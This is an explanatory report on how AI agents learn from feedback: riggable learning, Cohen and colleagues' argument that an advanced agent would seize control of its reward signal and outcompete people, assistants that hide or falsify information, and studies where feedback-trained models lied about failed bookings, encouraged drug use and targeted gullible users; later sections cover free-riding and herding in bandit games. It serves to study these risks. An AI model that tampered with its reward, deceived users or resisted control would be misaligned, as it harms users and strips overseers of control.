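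In the grid, the default policy was to walk to the mother, so the right reward was whatever she would say. A robot with this counterfactual goal went straight to the money or the stethoscope when it already knew her answer. When the parents' answers were independent, the ordinary robot asked the father because he was closer. It earned 5.2 by its own scoring, but only 2.45 by the mother's standard. The counterfactual robot walked further and earned 5.0.

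The drawback is that developers must settle much in advance that they would prefer to leave open, including the default and the precise definitions of terms such as "asking" and "parent". Armstrong and colleagues add that if people can modify a learning process while the agent is running, the process will almost certainly be riggable. Removing the agent's influence may therefore also prevent people from correcting a mistake. The agent must also estimate what would have happened in a situation that never arose, which is easy in a grid but hard when the estimate concerns a person's opinions.

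Removing all influence would also go too far, because experiments are a form of influence. Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, separate influence for information from influence for control. An agent influences something for information if it benefits only through its own later choices. For example, an assistant that shows a user two drafts to see which they prefer gains only by writing a better draft afterwards. If it flatters the user just before asking for a rating, it is exerting influence for control, because it gains from the rating itself.

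### Is the goal the world or the signal?

The child could rig its learning because it knew what each parent would say. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an advanced agent has a similar opportunity whenever it receives its reward through a physical signal.

Cohen explains the argument in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He imagines a box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which correctly measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. Everything the agent has experienced fits both the hypothesis that its reward is the number on the box and the hypothesis that its reward is the number the camera reads.

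The agent can test this by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward will match the number on the paper, which refutes the first hypothesis. If the second is true, the best plan is to control what the camera sees and stop anyone from interfering. No observation can refute the idea that the signal is what matters, because the agent receives every reward through the signal.

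A better measure of what people want wouldn't solve this problem, since the box is already perfect. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) makes a related distinction between two kinds of reward hacking, in which an agent obtains reward in an unintended way. Either the scoring rule is flawed, or the rule is reasonable but the environment lets the agent get around it. Cohen's example is the second kind.

### Testing the premises

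The argument rests on six premises, and Cohen grants that some of them can fail.

**The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would.** Cohen's example is an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games and has to work out what scores points in each. A system that does one narrow task may never need such hypotheses.

Critics have challenged this premise more than the others. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues against assuming that trained systems aim at reward. Training strengthens whatever behaviour led to reward, but the resulting system need not represent reward at all, let alone pursue it. The interviewer compares this to breeding from whichever dog in a litter does a task best, which improves the dogs over generations without any of them knowing about the selection.

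Cohen replies that an agent that learns new goals as it goes must treat some observation as evidence about its goal, such as a score on a screen or a user saying "perfect". The agent can intervene in that observation, whatever we call it. This reply is good if hearing "perfect" is itself the goal, but weaker if the agent treats the word as evidence of something else, such as the user's satisfaction. An agent that has faked the word knows that it has, so it can't learn anything about the user from hearing it. The dispute is therefore mostly about what a trained system comes to treat as its goal, and the argument alone can't settle that.

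Human evolution is a possible counterexample, because natural selection favours people who leave more descendants, yet few people directly try to do so. Cohen responds that evolution is slow and works only through real lives, while a developer can also train a system on imagined situations. He expects better algorithms to be much faster at discarding policies that don't maximise reward. This forecast is reasonable, but it concerns future training methods.

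**The agent plans rationally and understands the value of information.** Cohen thinks ordinary progress will produce such agents unless developers deliberately design an exception, as he has in his theoretical work.

**The agent doesn't start out almost certain that its goal is the state of the world.** Cohen accepts that a chess program could fail this condition, because "I get reward for winning" explains its experience far more simply than a hypothesis involving a computer on Earth that evaluates its games. But an agent that already has to understand cameras and computers needs little extra complexity to represent the signal hypothesis.

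A developer could try to teach the agent otherwise by covering the camera a few times and pressing a button to mark those rewards as invalid. The signal hypothesis then becomes "whatever the camera sees, unless someone presses the button", which fits the data equally well. But this version is slightly more complicated, and Cohen would like researchers to find out whether enough steps like this could make an agent dismiss the signal hypothesis.

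Testing loses the agent little reward, so it can be worthwhile even for an unlikely hypothesis if enough rounds remain. Suppose the agent earns 0.6 per round and gives a probability of 0.1 to the hypothesis that the signal is what counts, in which case it would earn 1 per round by controlling the signal. A test that loses it 1 in total is worthwhile if more than 25 rounds remain, because the expected gain over 25 rounds is 0.1 × 0.4 × 25 = 1. If the probability is one in a billion, more than 2.5 billion rounds must remain. A very low initial probability therefore prevents testing only by agents that don't plan extremely far ahead. The calculation leaves out the chance that people notice the test and switch the agent off.

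The last two premises are that **some available plan would secure control of the signal, and that the agent could outwit people who tried to stop it**. They limit the argument to extremely capable agents. If both hold, the agent would keep using resources to make its reward slightly more secure. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and his colleagues conclude that it would outcompete people for resources such as energy, leaving none for growing food. In the interview, Cohen says that a weaker agent would expect people to shut it down if it did anything that looked bad, so tampering would be a poor plan. This makes the argument hard to check, because an agent too weak to get away with tampering would behave well whether or not the other premises were true.

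METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents involved in a July incident seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their evaluation was scored. This fits the premises about forming and testing hypotheses, but it is weaker evidence for the conclusion, because an agent may also study a scoring rule to find out what its task is.

An agent's intentions are hard to infer from its behaviour, even in a controlled test. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes text games in which researchers planted opportunities to cheat, such as a readable file containing the solution. They told the agent to follow the rules of the game but didn't specify which files it could open. An agent that opened the solution might have been cheating deliberately or just looking around, and the paper leaves the question open.

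### Can developers remove the incentive?

Everitt and Hutter don't expect isolating or encrypting the reward function to work indefinitely, because a capable enough agent may find a way around most defences. They prefer to change the agent's objective, and describe changes that remove its incentive to tamper with its reward function. Cohen and colleagues discuss myopia, imitation learning, quantilization, risk aversion and inverse reinforcement learning, and have concerns about all five. Quantilization means choosing at random from the better actions in some ordinary range, instead of searching for the best one.

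A myopic agent cares only about its next few rewards, so a test takes up more of the time it cares about, and it has less to gain from control. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen finds it hard to imagine an agent taking over the world for an hour's reward. But an agent that could tamper with the clock might extend the hour, so the safe limit depends on how long the tampering would take.

He also describes combining myopia with isolation. The agent and a human operator share a sealed room, the agent can only display text, and it cares only about rewards it receives before the door opens. It might still persuade the operator to reward false answers, but it would have no reason to influence what they do after leaving. The disadvantage is that the rest of the world would benefit only from what the operator understood.

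A risk-averse agent judges each plan by the worst outcome predicted by any model that explains its past experience fairly well. The upper confidence bound rule does the opposite, giving untried options the highest scores. A sufficiently pessimistic agent avoids unfamiliar actions, including attempts to seize control of its reward. Because it explores less, it will presumably also miss unfamiliar actions that would have helped its users.

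Inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games take a different approach. In an assistance game, the human's preferences are fixed before play begins, and the assistant knows it can't change them. Its learning is therefore uninfluenceable if it has the right model of how people behave. Such an assistant gains nothing by faking evidence for itself, but it may still gain by changing what the human sees.

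### Why a helpful assistant might hide information

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, study assistants that share the human's goals exactly, in games where neither player sees everything. They say an assistant interferes with observations if it gives the human less information than an otherwise equivalent action would have given. They find three reasons for an assistant to interfere.

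The first is to pass on something that only the assistant knows. In one example, a user lists the available versions of a software package. The assistant knows which versions will work on the user's computer but can't send a message, so it hides the ones that won't. The user then picks one that works.

The assistant no longer has this reason if it knows nothing that the user doesn't, or if it can freely tell the user what it knows. The reason also depends on how we describe the assistant's behaviour. If the user knows that the assistant always removes incompatible versions, they learn more from the shorter list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of strategies always avoids interference in this broader sense, which assumes that the user understands the assistant's whole policy.

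The second reason is to find out what the user wants. Suppose a user is choosing between two computers for a job. She cares a lot about whether a computer is built for graphics processors or ordinary ones, and a little about who made its processor. Both computers are the ordinary type, so her choice will reveal only which manufacturer she prefers. If the assistant makes one of them look like a graphics machine, her choice will reveal which type she wants, which will help the assistant when it later has to choose between the two types for her.

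Some invented numbers illustrate why this may be worthwhile. Suppose the right type is worth 10 and the right manufacturer is worth 1, and the assistant initially has no idea which type or manufacturer she prefers.

| | User's own choice | Assistant's later choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest display | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| False display | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |

The false display is an experiment in this report's sense, because the assistant gives up 0.5 now to gain 5 later. In Everitt and Hutter's terms, it is influence for information. The example shows that an assistant can have reason to mislead a user even when it acts entirely for that user's benefit.

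This incentive disappears if the user and the assistant can both send messages freely, because the user can then state her preference. It can remain if only the assistant can send messages. The incentive also disappears if the user plays optimally, but that could require a prearranged code in which choosing the first computer means "I prefer graphics machines". Few users would choose a computer they like less to send such a signal.

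In practice, an assistant can usually ask. Emmons and colleagues point out that asking before each of many decisions would be cumbersome, and that messages take effort and can be misunderstood. An assistant therefore has the most reason to use a false display when it could replace many questions. The calculation also assumes that the user doesn't mind false information in itself. If being misled were worth −5 to her, the false display would total 5.5 and the honest one would be better. An assistant that is unsure of her preferences should also consider that she might mind being misled.

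The third reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose a user chooses between two settings. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. A full manual shows which is better and by how much, while a summary only identifies the better one. The user follows the noisy-choice formula, so they make fewer mistakes when the gap in value seems larger. With the summary, they always expect a gap of 4.

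When β is 1, the user's expected reward is 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. The summary helps because it prevents mistakes when the true gap is only 1. This advantage vanishes as users become more reliable, and it reverses for very unreliable users. When β is 0.1, the manual gives 2.60 and the summary 2.39, because knowing that the gap is 7 makes the user more careful when a mistake would lose the most reward. Emmons and colleagues prove that for any level of reliability below perfect, there is a game in which the assistant has a reason to interfere. Unlike the other two incentives, this one can arise even when neither player has private information.

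By this definition, many ordinary summaries count as interference, so a rule against all interference would be too strict. In simulations, an assistant could hide products from a shopper. Doing so let it convey what it knew but also destroyed information that only the shopper had. The assistant's incentive to interfere grew with the amount of information it had that the shopper lacked.

Interference isn't always the best policy, even when possible. In another example from the paper, an assistant installs software that works half the time, and the user then decides whether to run an experiment. The experiment is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without an error log, the user should skip the experiment and get 0. With a log, they run it only after a success, for an expected reward of 0.5, so the best assistant turns the log on. A model that instead learns to earn approval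 may have a reason to hide the error, as earlier work cited by Emmons and colleagues shows for RLHF.

### Manipulation learned from user feedback

In 2024, Williams and colleagues tested the effects of training language models directly on users' approval. They trained open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on ratings from simulated users in four settings, including therapy and travel booking. Training rewarded the best-rated conversations and penalised the worst-rated. Emmons and colleagues cite the work as evidence that optimising for human feedback teaches language models to mislead people.

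The agents reliably learned harmful behaviour. A booking assistant whose tool always failed learned to tell users that their bookings had gone through. A therapy chatbot learned to encourage users' dangerous behaviour, including drug use.

When only 2% of users wrote messages suggesting they were gullible, the models also learned to manipulate those users while behaving normally with almost everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed little change in several cases, because nothing in the tests resembled those users.

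Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Adding examples of harmless behaviour to the training data rarely helped much. In the booking task, using another model to remove harmful conversations before training stopped the assistant from lying about successful bookings, but it began trying to talk users out of booking at all.

These results bear on the objection that trained systems need not aim at reward. The models' written reasoning occasionally included an admission of exploiting a user, but much more often it included a justification of the harmful advice as good for the user. Training can therefore select for manipulation even if the model never tries to get a high rating, so the objection could be correct and users would still have little protection.

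The models were small by current standards, and the users were simulated. In 2025, the GPT-4o episode showed that training on users' ratings can also contribute to flattery in a released product. That flattery wasn't confined to a small group, so it isn't evidence of targeting. To check for targeting, a developer would have to test a model with the kinds of users it might learn to treat differently, because an average over all users could hide the harm.

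### When the agent changes what people want

The assistance games above assume that the user's preferences stay fixed, but an agent that talks to someone every day may change what that person wants. Everitt and Hutter warn that an agent that learns from continuing feedback could manipulate a user into giving feedback that raises the agent's reward without benefiting the user. It is harder to judge whether a lasting change in taste counts as manipulation, because the user may sincerely approve of the result.

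Suppose a music service can play classical pieces, which a user currently values at 6, or pop songs, which they value at 3. It could also play pop until the user comes to value it at 9.

| Preferences that count | Keep playing classical | Cultivate a taste for pop |
|---|---|---|
| The user's at the start | 6 | 3 |
| The user's at the end | 6 | 9 |

A service that aims to satisfy the user's final preferences will change the user's taste. Its learning process is riggable, because its own choices determine which preferences it serves. Using the user's initial preferences instead removes the incentive to do this, but the service would then ignore any later changes of mind, including those it didn't cause.

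Armstrong and colleagues' remedy suggests, as a compromise, counting the preferences the user would have had at the end without the service. This allows for changes that would have happened anyway, but it gives no weight to changes the service causes, even when people welcome them. The numbers above would apply equally well to a good music teacher, whose students may take lessons to acquire tastes they don't yet have.

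The arithmetic doesn't distinguish a teacher from a manipulator, but other facts may help, such as whether the user asked for the change, knew it was happening and would still endorse it after hearing how it came about. A developer can also use Everitt and Hutter's distinction to ask whether the service would score higher after the user's taste changed even if its own later choices stayed the same. If so, the service has an incentive to change the user's taste, regardless of what it also learns by doing so.

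## What happens to experimentation when everyone sees the results?

In the reply-style example, trying the new style lowered an assistant's expected reward by 0.06 in that round and raised it by 0.06 in each later round. Now suppose two assistants serve the same user and see each other's results. They choose styles simultaneously in round one, then have two more rounds to use what they learned. To keep the arithmetic short, we count only what they learn in round one.

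One trial is then worth 0.12 to each assistant, but only the one that makes it loses 0.06. If both try, the two results are worth about 0.14 to each, because a failure in one trial can correct for a lucky success in the other. The table shows how much one assistant gains compared with never trying.

| | The other tries | The other waits |
|---|---|---|
| Try | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Wait | 0.12 | 0 |

Each assistant would rather experiment if the other is going to wait, and wait otherwise. Economists call it free-riding when an agent experiments less because it can learn from others' results instead.

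An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. This game has two equilibria in which one assistant tries and the other waits, but the game doesn't determine which one tries. In the only equilibrium where both follow the same strategy, each tries with a probability of about 0.6. About one time in six, neither tries and both learn nothing. About one time in three, both try, although the pair would do better if only one did. Each assistant's expected gain is 0.07, compared with 0.09 if they tossed a coin to decide which one tries.

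### Many agents with a shared unknown

*Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) extended the bandit problem to several agents who can learn from one another's trials, which makes information a public good. Keller and colleagues study the same situation with the exponential bandit. Each of N agents has its own safe arm and risky arm. The risky arms are either all good or all bad, but successes come to each agent independently. Every agent sees what the others do and earn, so they all hold the same belief p that the risky arms are good.

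Keller and colleagues give the example of health authorities in different places deciding how many patients should receive a new drug. If one authority has a success with the drug, the others can adopt it too. That success takes nothing away from the other authorities, whereas a firm's success can take users from its competitors.

Suppose first that the agents cooperate to maximise their average payoff. The one-step argument for a single agent still applies, except that a success now raises the income of all N agents from s to g. At the cooperative cutoff,

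$$s - g\,p_N^* = \frac{\lambda\, p_N^*\, N(g-s)}{r}$$

and, with μ again standing for r/λ,

$$p_N^* = \frac{\mu s}{\mu g + N(g-s)}$$

With s = 1, g = 2 and μ = 1, the cutoff falls from 1/3 for one agent to 1/4 for two and 1/7 for five.

Agents with a lower cutoff experiment more before they give up. Suppose they start with a belief of 1/2 that the risky arm is good. Before giving up, five cooperating agents use it for a combined 1.79 times the average time a good arm takes to produce a success, compared with 0.69 times for one agent. The five therefore have a 1/6 chance of abandoning a good arm, instead of 1/2. They also finish sooner because they share the trials.

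Self-interested agents behave differently. Keller and colleagues first look for Markov equilibria, in which each agent's choice depends only on the current belief. In the only symmetric one, where every agent follows the same strategy, all experimentation stops when the belief falls to 1/3, however many agents there are, so they still abandon a good arm half the time.

| Agents | Cooperative cutoff | Chance of abandoning a good arm if they cooperate | Payoff per agent if they cooperate | Payoff per agent in the symmetric equilibrium |
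|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 50% | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 33% | 1.19 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 17% | 1.29 | 1.15 |

Starting from a belief of 1/2, four more agents would raise each agent's payoff per unit of time by 0.17 if all the agents cooperated, but they raise it by less than 0.03 in equilibrium.

The cutoff stays at 1/3 because an agent that bears the whole loss from a trial counts only its own gain from a success, which is g − s whether or not anyone else benefits. A developer who runs all the agents could remove the problem by having each agent count the others' rewards as its own.

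### How free-riding slows learning

The agents also slow down well before they reach the cutoff. At a belief of 0.4, a lone agent would use the risky arm all the time. In the symmetric equilibrium, each of two agents spends 14% of its time on it, and each of five agents spends about 3%. Together, the five agents therefore learn about a sixth as fast as one agent alone.

This is because an agent is willing to divide its time only when it is indifferent between the two arms. If the others were experimenting a lot, it would do better to wait for their results, and if they were hardly experimenting, it would do better to use the risky arm full-time. At a belief of 0.4, it is indifferent when the others together spend 14% of one agent's time on the risky arm. With two agents, the other one must do all of that experimenting, while with five, the other four share it.

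At this belief, each agent's payoff is 1.027 whether there are two agents or five, and a lone agent's is 1.025. The agents spend less on trials, but they wait so much longer for the results that they gain almost nothing from one another. As the belief approaches 1/3, they reduce their trials so steeply that, as Hörner and Skrzypacz point out, the belief never reaches 1/3.

### Why simple cutoffs don't work

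Keller and colleagues prove that no Markov equilibrium has every agent following a simple cutoff rule, as a lone agent does.

Suppose two agents, A and B, both plan to stop experimenting when their belief falls to 1/3. At a belief of 0.35, A could switch to the safe arm and leave the last trials to B. The group would carry out the same trials in total, a little more slowly, and A would no longer lose 0.3 per unit of time by taking part. B could reason the same way.

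Now suppose A stops earlier and B continues alone to 1/3. While A waits, anything it earns above the safe payoff of 1 comes from B's trials. A's own trials would be worth as much to it as B's, so A should also experiment when this extra amount is more than it would lose by experimenting. In the example, this happens at beliefs above 0.44. At 0.44, A's payoff is 1.13, so the extra amount equals the 0.13 per unit of time that A would lose by experimenting.

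B's payoff at the same belief is only 1.05, because B expects to carry out the remaining trials alone. Once A is experimenting, B would lose more than it gained from further trials, so B prefers to wait. The two agents therefore have to swap roles, with B using the risky arm just below a belief of 0.44 and the safe arm just above it, which is the opposite of a cutoff rule.

| Shared belief | A uses | B uses |
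|---|---|---|
| Above 0.46 | Risky arm | Risky arm |
| 0.44 to 0.46 | Risky arm | Safe arm |
| 0.33 to 0.44 | Safe arm | Risky arm |
| Below 0.33 | Safe arm | Safe arm |

This arrangement is an equilibrium, and its average payoff is higher than that of the symmetric one. At a belief of 0.4, A's payoff is 1.09 and B's is 1.03, compared with 1.03 for both in the symmetric equilibrium. Before rounding, B's payoff is very slightly lower than in the symmetric equilibrium, but the pair learns almost four times as fast because one agent uses the risky arm full-time. Keller and colleagues show that the agents do better still if they switch roles more often to share the trials more evenly.

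Taking turns speeds up learning, but it doesn't lower the final cutoff if the number of turns is finite. The last agent to take a turn is in the same position as an agent on its own, so it stops at 1/3. Keller and colleagues describe an equilibrium in which the turns keep getting shorter without end, so no agent has a last turn. The agents can then get close to the cooperative cutoff, though still more slowly than if they cooperated. This probably has little practical importance, because it requires infinitely many changes of role in a finite time, and the equilibrium disappears if agents can change arms only at fixed intervals.

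### The encouragement effect

Public results can also give an agent a reason to experiment more. In what Bolton and Harris call the encouragement effect, an agent experiments now because good results may lead others to experiment later, and it will learn from their trials.

*Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits* (Keller and Rady, 2010) identifies two conditions for the encouragement effect. The agent's trial must make others more likely to experiment later, and their later trials must be valuable to the agent. The exponential bandit fails the second condition. An agent who experiments at a belief below 1/3 can bring the others back only by having a success. But a success proves that the arm is good, so the agent can learn nothing from their later trials.

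Keller and Rady change the model so that a bad arm also pays out occasionally. A success is then evidence that the arm is good, but not proof, so the agents can still learn from one another afterwards. In every Markov equilibrium, at least one agent keeps experimenting at beliefs where a lone agent would have stopped.

The encouragement effect can be very small. *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (Hörner, Klein and Rady, 2021) gives an example with five agents where the safe arm yields 1, a good risky arm yields 1.5 on average and a bad one yields 0.3. A lone agent stops experimenting when its belief that the risky arm is good falls to 0.455. The five agents stop at 0.450 in the symmetric Markov equilibrium, while the cooperative cutoff is 0.270, so free-riding is still by far the stronger effect.

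The encouragement effect also appears in the bad-news version of the exponential bandit, where the shared belief rises while no breakdown occurs. Hörner and Skrzypacz describe an agent whose belief is just below the level at which the others would start using the risky arm. By experimenting briefly without a breakdown, the agent can raise the belief past that level, so that the others start too. In the good-news version, a period without news lowers the belief, moving it further from the level at which the others would join in.

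### Can agents hold one another to a better arrangement?

In a Markov equilibrium, agents' choices depend only on their current belief, so they can't respond when one of them stops experimenting too early. Hörner and colleagues find that much of the inefficiency comes from this restriction. If agents can react to one another's past choices, they can all use the risky arm while their belief is above some cutoff, and all stop experimenting if anyone switches to the safe arm too early. This discourages free-riding because an agent that switches early soon has no experiments by others to learn from.

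How well this threat works depends on how news arrives. In Bolton and Harris's model, payoffs fluctuate continuously, so each moment brings a little good or bad news. After a small piece of good news near the cooperative cutoff, the agents are still pessimistic enough to carry out the threat. Hörner and colleagues show that the agents can then achieve almost as much as they would by cooperating fully, provided they can respond to one another quickly enough.

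The threat is much weaker in the exponential bandit. After a success, everyone knows that the arm is good and will use it regardless of what anyone did before. If no success comes just above the cutoff, everyone is about to stop anyway, so the threat of free-riding does not deter an agent from stopping there, and the cutoff remains at 1/3. The agents can still keep one another experimenting full-time until they reach the cutoff. With five agents and a starting belief of 1/2, this raises each agent's payoff from 1.15 to 1.22, compared with 1.29 if they cooperated fully.

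Inconclusive successes fall between these cases. In the five-agent example, where the cutoff is 0.455 for a lone agent and 0.270 for a cooperating group, the best equilibrium has a cutoff of 0.399. Hörner and colleagues prove that the best equilibrium is fully efficient if a success at the cooperative cutoff would leave the agents too pessimistic to experiment alone. In this example, a success at 0.270 would raise the belief to about 0.65, which is above 0.455, so the condition fails.

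People may not find these equilibria. Hörner and colleagues cite a 2020 laboratory experiment in which Hoelzemann and Klein had people play the exponential bandit game. The participants tended to take turns, much as in Keller and colleagues' asymmetric equilibria, instead of following the best equilibrium. Designers could in principle build the better rule into software agents, but each agent would need to observe the others' choices and be sure that they would carry out the threat.

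### When one discovery makes the next possible

In a bandit problem, the options exist from the start, and agents only have to learn how good they are. Research often differs because a new method has to exist before anyone can improve on it. *Strategic Exploration for Innovation* (Li, 2021) models this with technologies arranged along a line. At each moment, an agent divides its effort between extending the frontier and earning a payoff from the best technology found so far. Quality varies randomly along the line, and neighbouring technologies are similar. All agents can use every discovery, as in open-source software.

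Agents still have a reason to free-ride, since exploring has no payoff by itself. But each advance gives everyone a better technology and a better starting point for the next advance. Li finds that every Markov equilibrium has an encouragement effect and that no agent free-rides all the time. If everyone were about to stop after a series of disappointments, an agent that had never explored would have a reason to explore alone, hoping for a result good enough to bring the others back.

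Li also finds that this effect outweighs free-riding as the group grows if the agents are patient enough and the technologies offer increasing returns to cooperation. Increasing returns require, among other things, that the benefit of cooperating grows without limit as more agents join. Under these conditions, the group explores further and further through disappointing results as it grows, though still too slowly. In Bolton and Harris's model, by contrast, each agent's share of time on the risky arm shrinks to zero as the group grows, at any belief where a greedy agent would choose the safe arm.

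The difference arises because a bandit with a fixed set of arms has a best arm, which limits how much an agent can gain from further trials. The free-riding results therefore apply better to a group of assistants choosing between two reply styles than to a group of researchers who build on one another's methods.

### Hiding results while choices stay visible

If visible results encourage free-riding, hiding them might encourage experimentation. In *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, Renault, Solan and Vieille (2025) study two agents who take turns choosing an arm. Each sees which arm the other chooses but not the resulting payoff.

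Suppose using the risky arm costs 1 each time. A good arm pays out 70% of the time and earns an average of 1 per use after the cost, while a bad arm never pays out. A payoff next period is worth 0.9 times as much as one now, and both agents initially think the arm has a 0.26 probability of being good.

With public results, the first agent tries the risky arm once. If the trial fails, the shared belief drops to 0.095, below the single-agent cutoff of 0.12, and neither agent tries again. A planner who cared about both agents would have wanted a second trial. With private results, there is an equilibrium in which the second trial happens. The second agent doesn't know that the first trial failed, so its belief is still 0.26 and it tries the arm too. Each agent then reveals its result by what it does next, because it continues with the risky arm only if it succeeded.

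An agent may also try to mislead the other. If both agents start with a belief of 0.30, a failure lowers the first agent's belief to 0.11, and on its own it would stop. But if it uses the risky arm again, the second agent may conclude that the first trial succeeded and make another trial. The second agent's later choices would then show the first how that trial went. The first agent would thus learn from two trials while making only one of them, which makes using the risky arm again worthwhile down to a belief of 0.10.

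The second agent allows for the possibility that the first is bluffing. Even so, Renault and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium, agents facing a bad arm try it at least as many times when results are private as when they are public. In equilibria where agents don't randomise and returning to the safe arm reveals that an agent has had no success, the number of trials is at most one below the social optimum and can be nearly twice the optimum. Such equilibria don't exist for all parameter values.

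More trials don't necessarily mean higher rewards. Agents that hide their failures may repeat trials that a shared record would have shown to be pointless. Agents also learn of each other's successes more slowly, because they can do so only by watching the other persist with the risky arm. A compromise is to let agents report their results after a delay. Renault and colleagues cite a 2015 model by Heidhues, Rady and Strack in which agents can talk freely but can't verify what they hear. These agents can reach the socially optimal number of trials if they start out optimistic enough.

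Hörner and Skrzypacz describe a model by Bonatti and Hörner in which collaborators see any breakthrough in a joint project, and work harder when they can't see each other's effort. When effort is visible, a collaborator who slacks off leaves the others more hopeful about the project than another failed attempt would have, so they work harder later. This makes slacking off more attractive. If the agents are watching for breakdowns instead of breakthroughs, they work harder when effort is visible, because slacking off then discourages the others, which punishes the agent that slacked off.

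### Do language models free-ride?

The agents in these models calculate what others will do many steps ahead, but language models may not. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, had ten copies of the small model Qwen2.5-7B play six group games for 20 rounds each, varying how many of the others' past choices each copy could see. In a bandit game where one agent's trial of an unknown option informed everyone, seeing more choices tended to improve the group's total reward or leave it unchanged. In a public-goods game, where each agent gains by letting others contribute, the group did best when agents couldn't see one another's choices.

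Ilami and Heydari's results are weak evidence about free-riding on experiments, because the study varied the visibility of choices but not of individual payoffs. In most of the games, agents tended to imitate the choices they saw. An agent that copies its peers may explore too little, but not because it is waiting for them to explore.

*From Solo to Social Learning* (2026) found a similar pattern in a bandit with a practically unlimited number of arms. All three language models it tested discovered fewer arms for themselves when they could observe their peers, and converged on the good arms others were already using. Some also used up their budget deliberating over whom to observe before they could act. Qwen agents completed a choice in 81% of rounds when they could observe others and in 98% when they worked alone.

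The researchers tried to fix both problems by reserving part of each agent's budget for acting and by forcing agents to explore independently. Forced exploration raised Qwen's reward, but its social agents still did slightly worse than its solo agents. If free-riding had been the only problem, the social agents should have done better once every agent had to explore, since they could also learn from their peers. They seem to have also had trouble using what they saw.

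## Why can a shared record stop people from trying alternatives?

Agents who expect to choose again can free-ride on others' experiments, but many people who use a shared record choose only once. A tourist picking a restaurant reads the reviews, eats, and perhaps adds a review. Trying an unfamiliar restaurant might help later tourists, but the tourist gains nothing from helping them and so goes wherever the reviews look best. A stream of such people behaves like a single greedy agent, even if everyone reads the record carefully and reports honestly.

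### Herding

People can also get stuck because they see what others chose but not how it turned out. Economists call this herding. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) traces the study of herding to several papers, including two from 1992, one by Banerjee and one by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch.

Suppose one of two restaurants is better, and each tourist has a private tip that is right 70% of the time. They arrive one at a time, see where earlier tourists went, and follow their own tip if the evidence is evenly balanced. If the first two choose the same restaurant, the third can infer that both had tips in its favour. Two tips outweigh one, so the third tourist goes there too, whatever their own tip was. That choice reveals nothing about the third tip, so the fourth tourist and everyone after them reason the same way. The crowd ends up at the worse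 restaurant about 16% of the time, although a hundred pooled tips would almost always identify the better one.

Sharing the tips would solve this problem, because together they contain the answer. Banihashem and colleagues study a different problem, in which nobody has a tip, everyone sees all past results, and people can learn about an option only if someone tries it.

### Failure with a full record

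Suppose everyone knows that option A succeeds half the time. Option B actually succeeds 80% of the time, but users know only its record, which contains a single trial. There is a 20% chance that this trial failed, and then users choose A forever, as a greedy agent would. If the trial succeeded, users choose B, but later failures can still bring its average below one half. Overall, there is a 25% chance that users eventually abandon B, assuming they stay with it when its average is exactly one half.

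A longer initial record helps if one option is much better. With ten recorded trials of B, the chance that users ever abandon it falls to about 1.5%. But if B succeeded only 55% of the time, they would still abandon it in two cases out of three, though each user would lose less.

Banihashem and colleagues prove much more general results for two options with unknown success rates. Each user gives an option a score and picks the option with the higher one. If an option has succeeded at an average rate x̄ over n trials, its score can lie anywhere in the range

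$$\bar{x} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\eta}{n}}$$

Unbiased users score an option at its average, optimists score it higher, and pessimists score it lower. η limits how far their scores can be from the average. A failure means that all but a few users choose the worse option. In the table, T is the number of users and c is a positive constant that may differ between rows.

| Users | Result |
|---|---|
| All unbiased | The chance of failure is at least proportional to the gap between the two success rates |
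| All pessimistic, by any amount | Much the same as for unbiased users |
| Any mixture within the range | The chance of failure is at least about e^(−cη) |
| All as optimistic as the range allows | Regret is at most about T e^(−cη) + η |
| A share q that optimistic, the rest anywhere in the range | Regret is at most about T e^(−cη) + η/q |

The chance of failure doesn't shrink as more users arrive, so expected regret grows in proportion to the number of users, whereas under a good bandit algorithm it grows only with the logarithm of that number. Failure is less certain here than in the example with option A, because a run of bad outcomes from the worse option can send users back to the better one.

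Optimism helps a lot. In the example, if η is 1 and B's only trial failed, an optimist gives B a score of 0 + 1 = 1 and tries it. Optimists would give up on B after five failures in a row at the earliest, which has a probability of 0.03%. But any fixed amount of optimism leaves some chance that they give up too early. The upper confidence bound rule avoids this by widening its range as the number of rounds grows, which ordinary users have no reason to do.

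The last row of the table suggests that a few optimists can do most of the exploring. If only one user in ten is an optimist, the η term becomes ten times as large, but the bound on the part that grows with the number of users stays the same.

Banihashem and colleagues find similar failures when users start with prior beliefs and update them by Bayes' rule. They also cite research showing that a greedy rule can work well when very many options are nearly as good as the best. It can also work well when users differ enough.

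### When each user can explore briefly

A user who makes several choices has some reason to explore for their own benefit. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026) ask in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* whether this incentive is enough to prevent failures. In their model, each user sees the whole record, makes m choices in a row and leaves. For example, someone who wants an AI to write their CV may try several prompts and keep the best result.

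They prove that for any fixed m, users have a positive chance of permanently abandoning the better option, so expected regret still grows in proportion to the number of users. This is true whether users care about their total, best or worst result. The proof assumes that each try takes a little effort and that users can skip a turn.

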